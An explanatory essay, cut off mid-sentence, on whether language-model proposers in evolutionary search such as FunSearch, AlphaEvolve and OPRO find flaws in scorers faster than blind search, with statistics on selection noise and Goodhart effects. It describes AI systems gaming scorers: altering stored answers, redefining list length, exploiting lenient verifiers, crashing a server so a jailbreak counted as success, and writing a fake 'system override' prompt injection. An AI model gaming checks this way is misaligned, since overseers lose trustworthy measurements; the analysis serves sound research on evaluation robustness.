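# Do language models find flaws in a scorer faster than blind search?

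## The search loop, its scorer and what "faster" could mean

In automated search for programs and designs, a computer generates possible solutions to a problem, measures each one and builds further attempts on those that measured best. This suits problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Evolutionary computation, which takes its vocabulary from natural selection, has used such methods for decades. More recently, researchers have used large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and code to continue a given text, to generate the solutions. The practice has spread well beyond research. Google opened its system AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026, and the announcement, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), lists companies that apply it to warehouse routes, demand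 forecasts and chip design.

The proposer is whatever generates the next attempt, whether a language model, a random edit or a fixed enumeration. Each attempt is a candidate, which may be a program, a prompt or a design. The scorer is the automatic procedure that gives each candidate a number, such as a test suite, a simulator or another model acting as judge. It covers only what its writer thought to include, so a candidate can score highly and still do the job badly. The question is whether a language model finds such candidates sooner than random edits or fixed enumeration would.

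### One turn of the loop

In online bin packing, for example, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin immediately. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a test version in which each bin holds 150 units and item sizes run from 20 to 100. A candidate is a short program that gives a number to every bin with room for the incoming item. Fixed code then puts the item in the bin with the highest number. The search starts from best fit, the textbook rule that picks the bin with the least room left.

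Suppose two bins are open, with 65 and 80 units free, and an item of size 50 arrives. The best-fit rule picks the first bin and leaves 15 units free, too few for any later item. The proposer submits an edited rule: use the tightest-fitting bin only if the gap would be close to zero, and otherwise prefer a roomier one. This rule picks the second bin and leaves 30 units free, enough for a small item. The scorer runs the new program on 100 sequences of 120 items, counts the bins used and compares the total with a lower bound on the number needed. If the program does well, it is added to the stock of good programs, and on a later turn of the loop the proposer receives it as material for another edit.

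Such a search has produced rules much like this one. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) started from best fit and tested the winning rule on standard benchmark problems not used in the search. On the set with the most items, best fit used 4.94% more bins than the lower bound, and the new rule used 2.47% more than the lower bound.

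### Who makes the edit

Genetic programming, the older form of the method, edits programs at random, either changing a symbol in one or swapping fragments between two. Each edit changes a program, as Peng and colleagues put it, "without knowledge of what it computes". In the bin-packing rule, a random edit is as likely to turn a minus sign into a plus as to improve a threshold. The scorer then filters out the failures. Blind search means any search that proposes candidates without considering what they mean. It includes genetic programming with random edits, random sampling from a fixed vocabulary, and brute force.

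FunSearch, built by Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is an evolutionary search in which a language model makes the edits. It keeps programs in several separate populations. For each edit, it draws two programs from one population, favoring high scores and short code, and labels them version 0 and version 1 in order of score. It then adds an empty header for version 2, and the model completes the text. The system discards programs that run too long or return invalid output. Every four hours, it clears the weaker half of the populations and restarts each of them from a single strong program. The published results took on the order of a million samples. The best-known result concerns the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three on a line.

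*Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) says the FunSearch team, Romera-Paredes and colleagues, reported that genetic algorithms with random mutations failed to find the same admissible sets (the building blocks for large cap sets) as FunSearch. The team attributed part of the difference to the model's bias toward code that resembles the human code it learned from. But that comparison concerns finding good solutions with a sound scorer. The model's advantage may not carry over to finding flaws, because an exploit may look nothing like the code people write.

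*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to FunSearch that edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch evolved a single function of ten or twenty lines. Its prompts can include earlier programs with their scores and outputs, along with instructions or papers on the problem. It needs only thousands of samples, while FunSearch used millions. The user writes the scorer, typically as one function called "evaluate".

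The same loop works on prompts. In OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), the candidates are instructions such as "Let's think step by step", and the score is the share of questions that a second model answers correctly when given the instruction. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, show the proposer the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, in ascending order, and ask eight times for a new one that scores higher. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this led to "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2% on the test questions, against 71.8% for the best known human-written instruction. The effect of wording is hard to predict from meaning, as "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored only 49.4%.

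### What a model knows and what it learns from scores

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and OPRO use language-model evolution, in which a model builds on earlier high-scoring candidates and the scores determine which candidates survive. Its proposals, unlike those of brute force, depend on both the meaning of code or text and earlier scores. In independent sampling, proposals still depend on meaning but not on earlier scores, because the same model receives the task many times without seeing any earlier candidate or score.

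| Method | Do proposals depend on meaning? | Do earlier scores shape later proposals? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, brute force | No | No |
| Genetic programming with random edits | No | Yes, through the choice of parents |
| Independent sampling from a language model | Yes | No |
| Language-model evolution | Yes | Yes, through the choice of parents and through the prompt |

If an exploit appears in the first few dozen independent samples, the model could produce it without feedback from the scorer. If it appears only in the evolving loop, the search found it by following the scores. And if genetic programming finds it just as soon, the model's grasp of meaning didn't make the search any faster.

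FunSearch's results seem to have come mostly from its score-guided search. Alexander Novikov, one of its developers, recalled that the models of the time had no advanced knowledge of the problem and that the creativity came from "hill climbing in the code space". His account appears in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about machine-learning systems that surprised the people who built them. The model's contribution has probably grown since. Novikov and colleagues found no benefit from larger models in FunSearch but a clear benefit in AlphaEvolve. The prompts also became richer, however, so the model's own contribution is hard to isolate.

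A language model's knowledge can also include memorized solutions. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) warns that any model trained after the FunSearch article may have had the record-breaking cap set program in its training data, and so could produce it with no feedback. Models may likewise have memorized well-known tricks against well-known scorers.

It is still unclear how much the evolving loop adds over independent sampling. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) note in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* that evolution sometimes clearly outperforms baselines such as independent sampling, but that the gains depend heavily on the task, the starting program, the scorer and the model.

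### Luck and loopholes

A high score can mislead in two different ways. One is selection noise, random error in the score that favours lucky candidates. In OPRO, for example, Yang and colleagues saved money by scoring each GSM8K instruction on a random 3.5% of the 7,473 training questions, or roughly 260. For an instruction whose true accuracy is 80%, a score from that many questions has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so two equally good instructions can easily score a few points apart. A default run of 200 steps, with eight instructions per step, scores up to 1,600 of them. Some will happen to suit those 260 questions, and the loop keeps them. Rescoring the winner on the same questions would not reveal the luck, because the run used the same subset throughout and the second model answered without randomness. Fresh questions would reveal it, and Yang and colleagues did run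 their final instructions on the separate test set.

The other way is a structural flaw, a repeatable gap between the scorer and the task that raises the score of any candidate that hits it. A candidate that scores well for this reason is an exploit. Novikov described several from FunSearch. In one case, the scorer compared a program's output with a stored correct answer, and the search found code that located this answer in memory and altered it to make the target easier. Other programs returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary decimals, or changed their inputs. These anecdotes show that language-model evolution finds exploits without anyone asking for them, but Novikov didn't say how many candidates came before each one.

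Structural flaws arise because a scorer reduces a rich task to a number. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe that very different behaviours then share a score, so a flawed checker may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same mark. Few people foresee every such case. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and scientists working with AlphaEvolve, reports that subject experts spent many months uncovering the hidden constraints that steered the system toward valid solutions.

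The distinction between luck and a structural flaw matters because a proposer can find only the flaw. Luck can favor any kind of candidate. It depends on how many candidates compete, how much they differ and how small the test is, and the proposer's knowledge of code has little effect on it. Only certain candidates exploit a given structural flaw, and each proposer has a hit rate for that flaw, the probability that one of its candidates exploits it. One proposer may have a hit rate of one in fifty and another of one in a billion. Feedback can also raise the rate, because once an exploit is among the surviving candidates, the proposer sees it and can copy the trick.

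Fresh test cases also affect lucky candidates and exploits differently. A lucky candidate loses the inflated part of its selection score, but an exploit can keep its score on any number of new cases if the same faulty code marks them. A drop on held-out tests is therefore evidence of luck, or of a program tuned too closely to the cases it saw, but a steady score doesn't rule out an exploit. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs from AtCoder programming contests on the private tests that count for the ranking. On one problem, OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, gained 1,606 rating points, while ShinkaEvolve, a rival system, lost 1,610 even though its public score had improved. These results show how unreliable a public score can be, but not whether either system had found a loophole in the judge.

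### Four ways to be faster

A faster proposer may reach a flaw with fewer candidates, fewer tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write), less money or less time, and the ranking of proposers can depend on which of these is measured. A random edit uses no tokens and costs next to nothing, so blind search can need many more candidates than a language model and still spend less money. Peng and colleagues give a milder example among language models. Their system, which lets the model run its own experiments before submitting a candidate, matched the final quality of its rivals with far fewer scored candidates but at a comparable model cost.

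The best unit for measuring speed depends on which part of the search uses the most resources. Novikov and colleagues allow for around 100 hours of computation to score a single candidate, and when scoring takes that much computation, the number of candidates is nearly all that matters. Elapsed time also depends on the hardware. FunSearch, for example, typically ran 150 scoring processes in parallel. Chance affects all of these measures. Only four of 140 FunSearch experiments found the record cap set in eight dimensions, so a single fast or slow run is weak evidence about a proposer.

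There are three competing views on what to expect when the scorer has a flaw. One is that a language model will try the exploit within a few candidates, because its training text contains many test suites and simulators, along with ways around them. Random edits would have to assemble the same trick by chance.

The opposite view is that blind search should find many exploits first, because it lacks the plausibility prior, a language model's tendency to propose candidates that resemble the solutions people write. Many exploits look nothing like a normal solution.

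The remaining view is that the number of candidates matters more than how they are generated. If a search picks the best of enough candidates using an imperfect scorer, the winner's score will overstate its worth, whether a language model or a random edit produced it.

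## What the number of candidates does to the winning score

The winner of a search tends to have too high a score, even when each measurement is right on average, because a candidate is more likely to win when its measurement is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They studied decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate.

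Suppose three options are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates the value of each with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. An analyst who picks the option with the highest estimate therefore overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

The curse weakens when the options' true values differ more, because the best option then tends to get the highest estimate. If the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 on average. If they lie three apart, the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time and the average overestimate is only 0.07. These figures come from *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which replaced the original overestimates of 0.22 and 0.00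 after a reader noticed a mistake in the simulation. The curse therefore fades more slowly than the original article suggested.

### The size of the overstatement

A search loop compares far more than three candidates, and their true values vary. A candidate's true value is the score it would get on an unlimited supply of fresh test cases. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the scorer adds an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation e. Measured scores then have standard deviation σ = √(s² + e²). The scorer's reliability, h² = s²/σ², is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from differences in the candidates' true values.

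Under these assumptions, the best guess of a candidate's true value is the average score plus h² times the difference between the candidate's measured score and the average, where h² is the reliability. If the average is 70 and the reliability is one half, the best guess for a candidate that scores 80 is 75, and the other five points are probably luck.

It remains to work out how far above average the winner will score. Let κₙ be the expected maximum of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. It is 0.85 for three draws and 1.54 for ten. The winner's measured score is then σκₙ above average, and its true value is only h²σκₙ above average. The difference is the overstatement:

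overstatement = (1 − h²)σκₙ

If the candidates are all equally good, h² is zero and the whole lead is due to luck, as with the three worthless options. If the scorer makes no random errors, h² is 1 and the overstatement disappears.

κₙ grows very slowly. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the formula κₙ ≈ (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴ for anything from two draws to 100 million. It puts κₙ at 3.24 for 1,000 draws and 3.73 for 6,000. A common shortcut, √(2 ln n), is too high at these sizes. It gives 4.17 for 6,000 draws, and for four draws it gives 1.67 where the correct value is 1.03.

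### From ten candidates to 6,000

Suppose true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. Then σ is about 1.41 and the reliability is one half, so half of the winner's lead is luck. The table gives averages over many searches, relative to the average candidate.

| Candidates | κₙ | Winner's measured score | Winner's true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
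| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 6,000 | 3.73 | 5.27 | 2.64 | 2.64 |

A team that looked only at the score would think that testing 6,000 candidates had produced an improvement of 5.27, when the real improvement was half that. But if the team had stopped at ten candidates to limit this overstatement, the real improvement would have been only 1.09. When the noise is independent and normal, each extra candidate increases both the overstatement and the winner's expected true value.

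This is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable when people optimize for it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call it regressional Goodhart, one of four forms they distinguish, and model it as M = G + normal noise, where G is the goal and M is the measure. Selecting for a high M also selects for high noise, so G comes out lower than M, but still higher than without selection. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Taller players are better on average, but the tallest is probably not the best.

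The same work calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayesian statistics offers a correction. Smith and Winkler also proposed one. The correction shrinks each score's distance from the average by the factor h². If every candidate takes the same test, this changes the reported score but not the winner. It can change the winner when some candidates take longer tests than others. Suppose true accuracies average 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points. One prompt gets 80% on 20 questions, and another gets 78% on 500. The correction lowers the first estimate to about 72% and the second only to 77%, so the prompt with the lower raw score is probably more accurate.

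### What the proposer changes about luck

The proposer has some influence on the overstatement because it determines how much the candidates differ in quality. For a fixed scorer, the formula can also be written as e²κₙ/√(s² + e²), which grows as s, the spread in the candidates' quality, shrinks. The overstatement is therefore larger when a proposer keeps submitting slight rewordings of one idea than when its candidates vary widely in quality.

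The prompt optimizer OPRO scores up to 1,600 instructions per run, and each score has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. For 1,600 candidates, κₙ is about 3.4. If all the instructions were equally good and their errors were independent, the winning score would overstate the winner's true accuracy by about 8.4 points. If the true accuracies instead varied with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the overstatement would be about 6 points.

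The real figure is probably lower, because OPRO's instructions all face the same questions and similar instructions tend to fail on the same ones. An error common to all candidates moves every score up or down together and can't decide which one wins. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, build this into the model. In their loop, a language model proposes K changes to a current version, called the incumbent, and the scorer measures each change as a gain over that incumbent. All K gains share one error, c, because they share the incumbent and the test items. Each gain also has an error of its own. If s is now the spread of the true gains and e is the spread of these separate errors alone, the overstatement is

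(1 − h²)σκ_K + E[c]

where σ and h² follow from s and e as before. E[c], the average of the shared error, is zero if the test items are fresh.

A language model's tendency to propose similar candidates therefore has two opposite effects on how much luck contributes to the winning score. The candidates differ less in real quality, so luck accounts for a larger share of the result. But their scoring errors also overlap, so picking the top score benefits less from luck. Neither effect involves finding loopholes in the scorer.

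The size of the test usually matters more than either. The standard error of a measured gain is √(v/N), where N is the number of test items and v is the variance of the gain on a single item. Hu and Tang found that v ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2. When v is 0.1, the standard error is about 8 percentage points for a 16-item test and 2 points for a 256-item test. A loop that uses the 16-item test can't detect most real improvements.

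### When more candidates make the pick worse

The result that the pick keeps getting better depends on the errors being normally distributed and unrelated to quality. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends critically on how often very large errors occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization of the measure is useless for the true goal, and strong when it does harm. Long-tailed errors, where huge ones are rare but not vanishingly so, make Goodhart's law more likely to apply.

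A small change to the worked example shows why. Suppose the scorer gives one candidate in a thousand an extra 10 points, whatever its quality. With ten candidates this hardly ever happens, and the winner's average true value is still about 1.1. With 100 candidates it is about 1.6. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one candidate gets the bonus, and a candidate with the bonus almost certainly wins. If only one has it, the search has in effect picked a candidate at random. Across all searches with 1,000 candidates, the winner's average true value drops to about 1.0. With 3,000, it is about 0.6.

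After that, the winner's quality recovers a little, because several candidates then have the bonus and the search chooses the highest-scoring one among them. It doesn't recover if the errors have a true long tail. A larger sample then brings a still larger error, which alone determines the winner, so the winner ends up no better than the average candidate.

A scorer can also have errors that favor bad candidates. For example, a test program might silently skip every case on which a candidate crashes and report the pass rate on the rest. A candidate that crashes on the hard cases is then scored only on the easy ones, so its score may rise as its quality falls. If the scorer in the worked example adds back 1.5 points for every point of true value a candidate lacks, the score tends to fall as quality rises. The highest-scoring of ten candidates is then on average about 0.7 points worse than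 a random one, and the highest-scoring of 6,000 is about 1.7 points worse. If the scorer adds back less than one point, selection still helps, but less than it would without this error.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a milder case, in which a scorer trained on examples may learn to reward length itself if informative answers tend to be long. Selecting answers by that score then produces longer answers that are no better.

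### Keeping changes that do harm

Even normally distributed noise can do damage when a loop repeatedly accepts changes. So far we have compared the winner with the average candidate. But an evolving loop replaces the incumbent with the winner, and the average candidate may be worse than the incumbent. Hu and Tang found this in their experiments, where most of the model's changes after the first were harmful.

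The paper's Proposition 3 covers the extreme case, in which every proposed change lowers true performance by the same amount, |μ|. In each generation, the loop measures K changes on a fresh test and accepts the one with the highest measured gain if that gain is above zero. This happens when the largest upward measurement error exceeds |μ|, which has probability p. True performance therefore falls by |μ|p per generation on average, while the loop's log shows every accepted change as an improvement.

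Suppose that each change lowers the true score by 1 percentage point and that the standard error of a measured gain is also 1 point. With one proposal per generation, the loop accepts a change 16% of the time. The measurement errors of the accepted changes average 1.53 points, so these changes appear to gain about half a point on average when each actually loses a point. After 20 generations the system is about 3 points worse. With four proposals per generation and independent errors, the loop accepts a change half of the time and the system loses 10 points. With 16 proposals it loses almost 19. More candidates make the result worse here because every candidate is harmful and each gives the loop another chance to accept one. A test with four times as many items would cut the loss with four proposals from 10 points to less than 2.

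Hu and Tang also call this regressional Goodhart. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, however, selecting on a noisy measure still raises the true value. The two results are consistent because they use different comparisons. The proposal with the best measured score is on average no worse than the other proposals, but in this loop all of them are worse than keeping the incumbent.

In theory, the remedy is to raise the threshold for accepting a proposal. If the errors are independent with standard deviation e, and the true effects of proposals have mean μ and standard deviation s, the loop should accept only measured gains above −μe²/s². With an average loss of 1 point and both standard deviations at 1 point, the threshold is 1 point. If s is only half a point, the threshold rises to 4 points. If every proposal has the same true loss, no measured gain is large enough. This rule is the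 best one for a single decision, but using it requires knowing μ and s.

Proposition 3 also assumes a fresh test in every generation, but most loops use the same test items throughout. An incumbent that scored well by luck then keeps that score, and a challenger without similar luck has to beat it. This may make the loop less likely to accept harmful changes, but it may also keep a lucky incumbent in place when a better candidate comes along.

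### The chance of hitting a structural flaw

A larger test reduces luck but doesn't fix a structural flaw. Many structural flaws are cases of what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart, in which selection pushes into a region where the link between measure and goal no longer holds. One of their examples is an instrument that reads wind speed too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for. Some structural flaws, though, appear under much more ordinary conditions.

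Wahi (2026) solves a small example exactly in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. A proposer can produce only five outputs, with fixed probabilities, and the search keeps the highest-scoring of n candidates. The average true value of a single candidate is 0.31. One scorer gives its highest marks to two rare and fairly poor outputs, which together make up 4% of proposals. With this scorer, the average true value of the selected output rises to 0.68 at eight candidates, falls to 0.29 at 100, and then approaches 0.10, the value of the rarest output. Another scorer gives its highest mark to a worthless output that makes up half of all proposals, and adding a second candidate lowers the average from 0.31 to 0.18. The proposer is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from which outputs the scorer overrates.

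The hit rate expresses this as a single number. If each candidate exploits a given flaw with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n candidates does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one proposer has a hit rate of 1 in 500 for some flaw and another has a hit rate of 1 in 100,000.

| Candidates | Hit rate of 1 in 500 | Hit rate of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 0.02% |
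| 200 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 2% |
| 200,000 | almost 100% | 86% |

After 200 candidates, the two proposers' chances of having hit the flaw are about 33% and 0.2%. After a million, roughly the number FunSearch used for its published results, both are practically certain to have hit it. A study that only records whether an exploit turned up by the end of a long run could therefore miss a large difference in speed, and a study with very short runs could find no exploits from either proposer.

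The first exploit takes 1/p candidates on average, which is 500 for one proposer and 100,000 for the other. Single runs vary widely. With a hit rate of 1 in 500, one run in ten hits the flaw within 53 candidates, and another one in ten still hasn't hit it after 1,150.

The formula gives the chance that an exploit appears, but to win, the exploit must also outscore the best honest candidate. In the worked example with normal noise, the best of ten honest candidates scores about 2.2 on average, and the best of 6,000 scores about 5.3. A single average candidate that gains 3 points from a flaw would probably win the small search but would usually lose the large one.

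### One flaw at a time

An informed proposer finds a given flaw in fewer candidates on average only if its hit rate for that flaw is higher than the blind proposer's. The average number of candidates needed is inversely proportional to the hit rate. In the example, the proposer with the higher rate, whether informed or blind, needs 1/200 as many candidates on average as the other.

The simplest blind search picks each symbol at random, so its hit rate for a particular program depends only on the vocabulary size and the program's length. With a vocabulary of 50 symbols, it writes a particular three-symbol program about once in 125,000 attempts and a particular ten-symbol program about once in 10¹⁷. At a million scored candidates per second, finding the ten-symbol program would take about 3,000 years on average. If many different programs exploit the flaw, their probabilities add up. Blind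 sampling therefore does well on flaws that a short program can exploit or that many candidates hit, however strange those candidates look. A language model's hit rate depends on how likely the model is to write such a program, which can't be calculated by counting symbols.

The ratio can also be above one for one flaw and below one for another in the same scorer. Suppose a language model hits flaw A once in 500 candidates and flaw B once in 100,000, while random edits hit A once in 100,000 and B once in 500. Both proposers then need about 500 candidates on average to find an exploit, but they will nearly always find different ones. If the scorer's author fixes flaw A, the language model will need 200 times as many candidates as random edits. Whether one proposer finds flaws faster in general therefore depends on which flaws scorers tend to have.

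The no-free-lunch theorem, a standard result in optimization, is the most general form of this point. Averaged over all possible ways of assigning scores to candidates, every search method does equally well, provided it never tries the same candidate twice, because the scores already seen carry no information about the untried candidates. If a flaw were equally likely to affect any candidate, knowledge of code wouldn't help find it. But people write real scorers, and their mistakes are hardly spread evenly over all possible programs, so the theorem doesn't predict a tie between language models and blind search. Any advantage has to come from a match between what the proposer tends to write and where the mistakes are, and only evidence about real scorers can show such a match.

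Feedback complicates the comparison because it can change the hit rate during a run. Suppose an exploit needs two unusual pieces of code, and a random edit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing each. If the scorer gives no credit until both are present, the same edit has to produce both, which takes about a million attempts. If it gives some credit for the first piece alone, the loop can keep that piece while searching for the second, and even blind edits need only about 2,000 attempts.

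### What picking the best of n can reach

When all n candidates come from a fixed proposer that sees no scores, an exploit can win only if at least one candidate is an exploit. The chance of that is at most np, where p is the chance that a single candidate is an exploit. A search with 100 samples therefore returns a one-in-a-million exploit at most once in 10,000 runs on average, however flawed the scorer is. For the two hit rates above, np at 200 candidates is 40% and 0.2%, close to the exact figures of 33% and 0.2%. Wahi points out that a language model normally gives every possible text some tiny probability, so an exploit is almost never strictly impossible. It can still be too unlikely to appear in a practical number of samples.

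A related bound limits how far selection can move the output away from what the proposer normally produces. Statisticians measure such a shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For the best of n it is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. Wahi takes this bound from earlier work, and it is easy to derive when there are no tied scores. Rank all possible candidates by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The winner has a rank of at most u only if all n candidates do, which has probability uⁿ. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of a candidate at rank u by nuⁿ⁻¹. For the very best candidate this factor is n. For a middling one in a search with ten candidates it is about 1/50. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners, and that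 average is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n.

The bound grows only with the logarithm of n, from about 1.4 for ten candidates to 7.7 for 6,000. Quantilizers, which pick at random from the top-scoring share of candidates, rely on a similar limit. But a small divergence doesn't guarantee a harmless result. Wahi gives a counterexample with three equally worthless outputs, each proposed a third of the time, and a scorer that wrongly rewards one of them. One method shifts the probabilities a good deal and lowers the rewarded output's probability to 15%. Another has a divergence about twenty times smaller but raises it to 40%, because it moves probability toward that output.

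Neither limit applies unchanged to language-model evolution, because the hit rate can rise during the run. The chance of an exploit is then at most the sum of the average hit rates over all turns. Suppose the hit rate is 1 in 100,000 for the first 100 candidates. Then a half-working trick gets into the prompt, and one in 20 proposals after that completes it. The chance of finding the exploit is 0.1% in the first 100 candidates and more than 99% in the next 100.

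## The view that language models go straight to the exploit

On this view, a language model often finds typical flaws as early as its first candidate, before any half-working trick has entered the prompt. It has an advantage over random edits because it was trained on many test suites, grading rubrics and accounts of cheating, and because it can write a complete trick in a single edit.

### What a model can guess and write at once

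Some tests treat two numbers as equal when they differ by less than a millionth. A programmer who sees such a test knows that an almost-equal value will pass, and a model that has read many such tests may try submitting one.

This kind of knowledge does help models solve legitimate problems quickly. The mathematician Terence Tao, who helped test AlphaEvolve on 67 problems with Google DeepMind, has said that it often produced the best known answer to a famous problem almost immediately. When that answer was a Gaussian, or bell curve, the system tended to guess it so early that the team had to disguise the problem to make it try anything else. A model might find a loophole just as easily if programmers have often written about it.

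*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the study of mathematicians working with AlphaEvolve, offers more direct evidence. Users in the study had a critique agent, a language model that reads the set-up of a new experiment and warns of likely exploits before the search begins. The agent was effective at spotting common exploits, but the AlphaEvolve team had put the common patterns into its prompt. Other exploits that it had missed still often emerged during the search.

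The other advantage of a language model is that it can make larger changes in a single step. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, the report on those 67 problems, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) contrast random character flips with the model's "intelligent, syntactically-aware modifications to the code". One of the 11 mathematicians in the interview study saw the system use such an edit against a scorer. It "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length," the user said.

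A Python program can define its own kind of list and decide what the standard length function returns for it. If a scorer uses that function to count the points in a candidate's answer and rewards higher counts, a candidate could return a list of three points for which the function returns a thousand.

The trick takes about 14 symbols of Python: a class definition, a method with a reserved name and a number to return. Having only some of these parts doesn't raise the score. Blind sampling from a vocabulary of 50 symbols would write a particular sequence of that length about once in 10²⁴ attempts. Many variants would work equally well, so the odds are better than that, but still far too low for a practical search. Genetic programming often uses a vocabulary of arithmetic and simple conditions, with no class definitions, in which case it can't produce the trick however long it runs.

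*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* attributes the ingenuity of AlphaEvolve's exploits to the language model that makes its edits. That is plausible for this example, but the study covered more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve and did not test any other way of making edits.

### AlphaEvolve and lenient verifiers

In mathematical problems, the scorer is usually a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed object meets the conditions and then measures how good it is. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited weaknesses in the verifier instead of solving the problem. One such weakness was that the verifier checked some conditions only at certain points, though they should hold everywhere.

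Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier tests it at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. The function −|sin(1000πx)| passes because it is zero at all of those points, but it is negative everywhere else.

Tao has described a similar case in geometry, where the task was to find a polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. The verifier counted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve promptly placed many of the vertices in almost the same spot, so the verifier counted their distances from any other vertex as equal. The remedy was to calculate exactly, or to assume the worst wherever a measurement was uncertain. For the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can be moved around a corner in a corridor, the team gave credit only for the parts of the sofa that provably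 stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. With that scorer, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known sofa.

"Promptly" is the closest these accounts come to measuring speed, and it may describe the speed of a search program rather than that of the language model. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve in what they call search mode for most of the 67 problems. In this mode, the language model writes a program that searches for an object, such as a polygon or a function, instead of writing the object down itself. The program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and can try as many as millions of possibilities. The scorer then scores the best object the program found.

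An ordinary numerical search that tries to make distances equal could easily push points together, since doing so requires no understanding that it is cheating. If the polygon came from search mode, the language model wrote the search program, but a largely blind search may have found the flaw. Such a search could also arrive at a function that dips below zero between test points, because the score doesn't penalize negative values there.

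Another experiment is harder to explain this way. AlphaEvolve had to write questions for weaker language models, which played characters in a logic puzzle and followed rules about when to answer truthfully. One question with a perfect score began with a fake notice of a "critical system override" and instructions to ignore earlier rules and tell the truth. It ended by asking whether the prize was behind a particular door. This is prompt injection, a well-known way of getting a language model to disregard its instructions. AlphaEvolve's model could have gotten the whole idea from public accounts of it, and random changes to a question would be very unlikely to produce a fluent fake override.

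Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) met a much cruder exploit. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they developed probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They also used AlphaEvolve to write jailbreaks, prompts meant to get past such defences. In early runs, AlphaEvolve sometimes made the jailbreak so long that the server crashed, and the scorer counted the missing response as a success. The team mitigated the problem by changing the scorer to count a missing response as a failure.

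This exploit requires only a long prompt. An edit operator that copies random passages of a prompt would also find it, perhaps in a few steps, provided the server accepted the text. The case therefore shows that a scorer can reward a crash, but it gives little support to the claim that a model's knowledge speeds up the discovery.

Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search about 2,500 probe designs. A large early improvement seemed to come partly from random starting values that happened to suit the scorer, and they reduced this noise by training each design several times. An early jump in the score is therefore weak evidence of an early exploit unless somebody has examined the candidate that produced it.

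Exploits are common enough that Google warns its customers about them. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page in the AlphaEvolve user guide, lists three risks. AlphaEvolve may raise one part of a combined score and neglect the others. It may break a constraint because the gain elsewhere outweighs the penalty. It may also find inputs that give an artificially high score, for example through rounding errors or leaked test data.

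Neglecting part of a score or accepting a penalty requires no knowledge of scorers, because any search that keeps the highest total will do both if the weights allow it. Some of the guide's countermeasures target more elaborate tricks. Google Cloud advises users to reject programs that contain Python tools for running arbitrary code or inspecting other objects. It also suggests being suspicious of any program that finishes within microseconds, since its answer is probably hard-coded. The guide doesn't include figures for how often any of these behaviors occur or how many candidates are generated before they appear.

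### The missing slice

The best-documented exploit of this kind comes from a search for ways to save memory. While a language model reads a long text, it stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache. Discarding the entries that matter least saves memory but usually lowers accuracy. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used the open-source system OpenEvolve to evolve the rule for choosing which entries to keep.

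A candidate gives every token a score and then returns the positions of the k highest-scoring ones, where k is the number of tokens the memory budget allows. The original program did this in one line:

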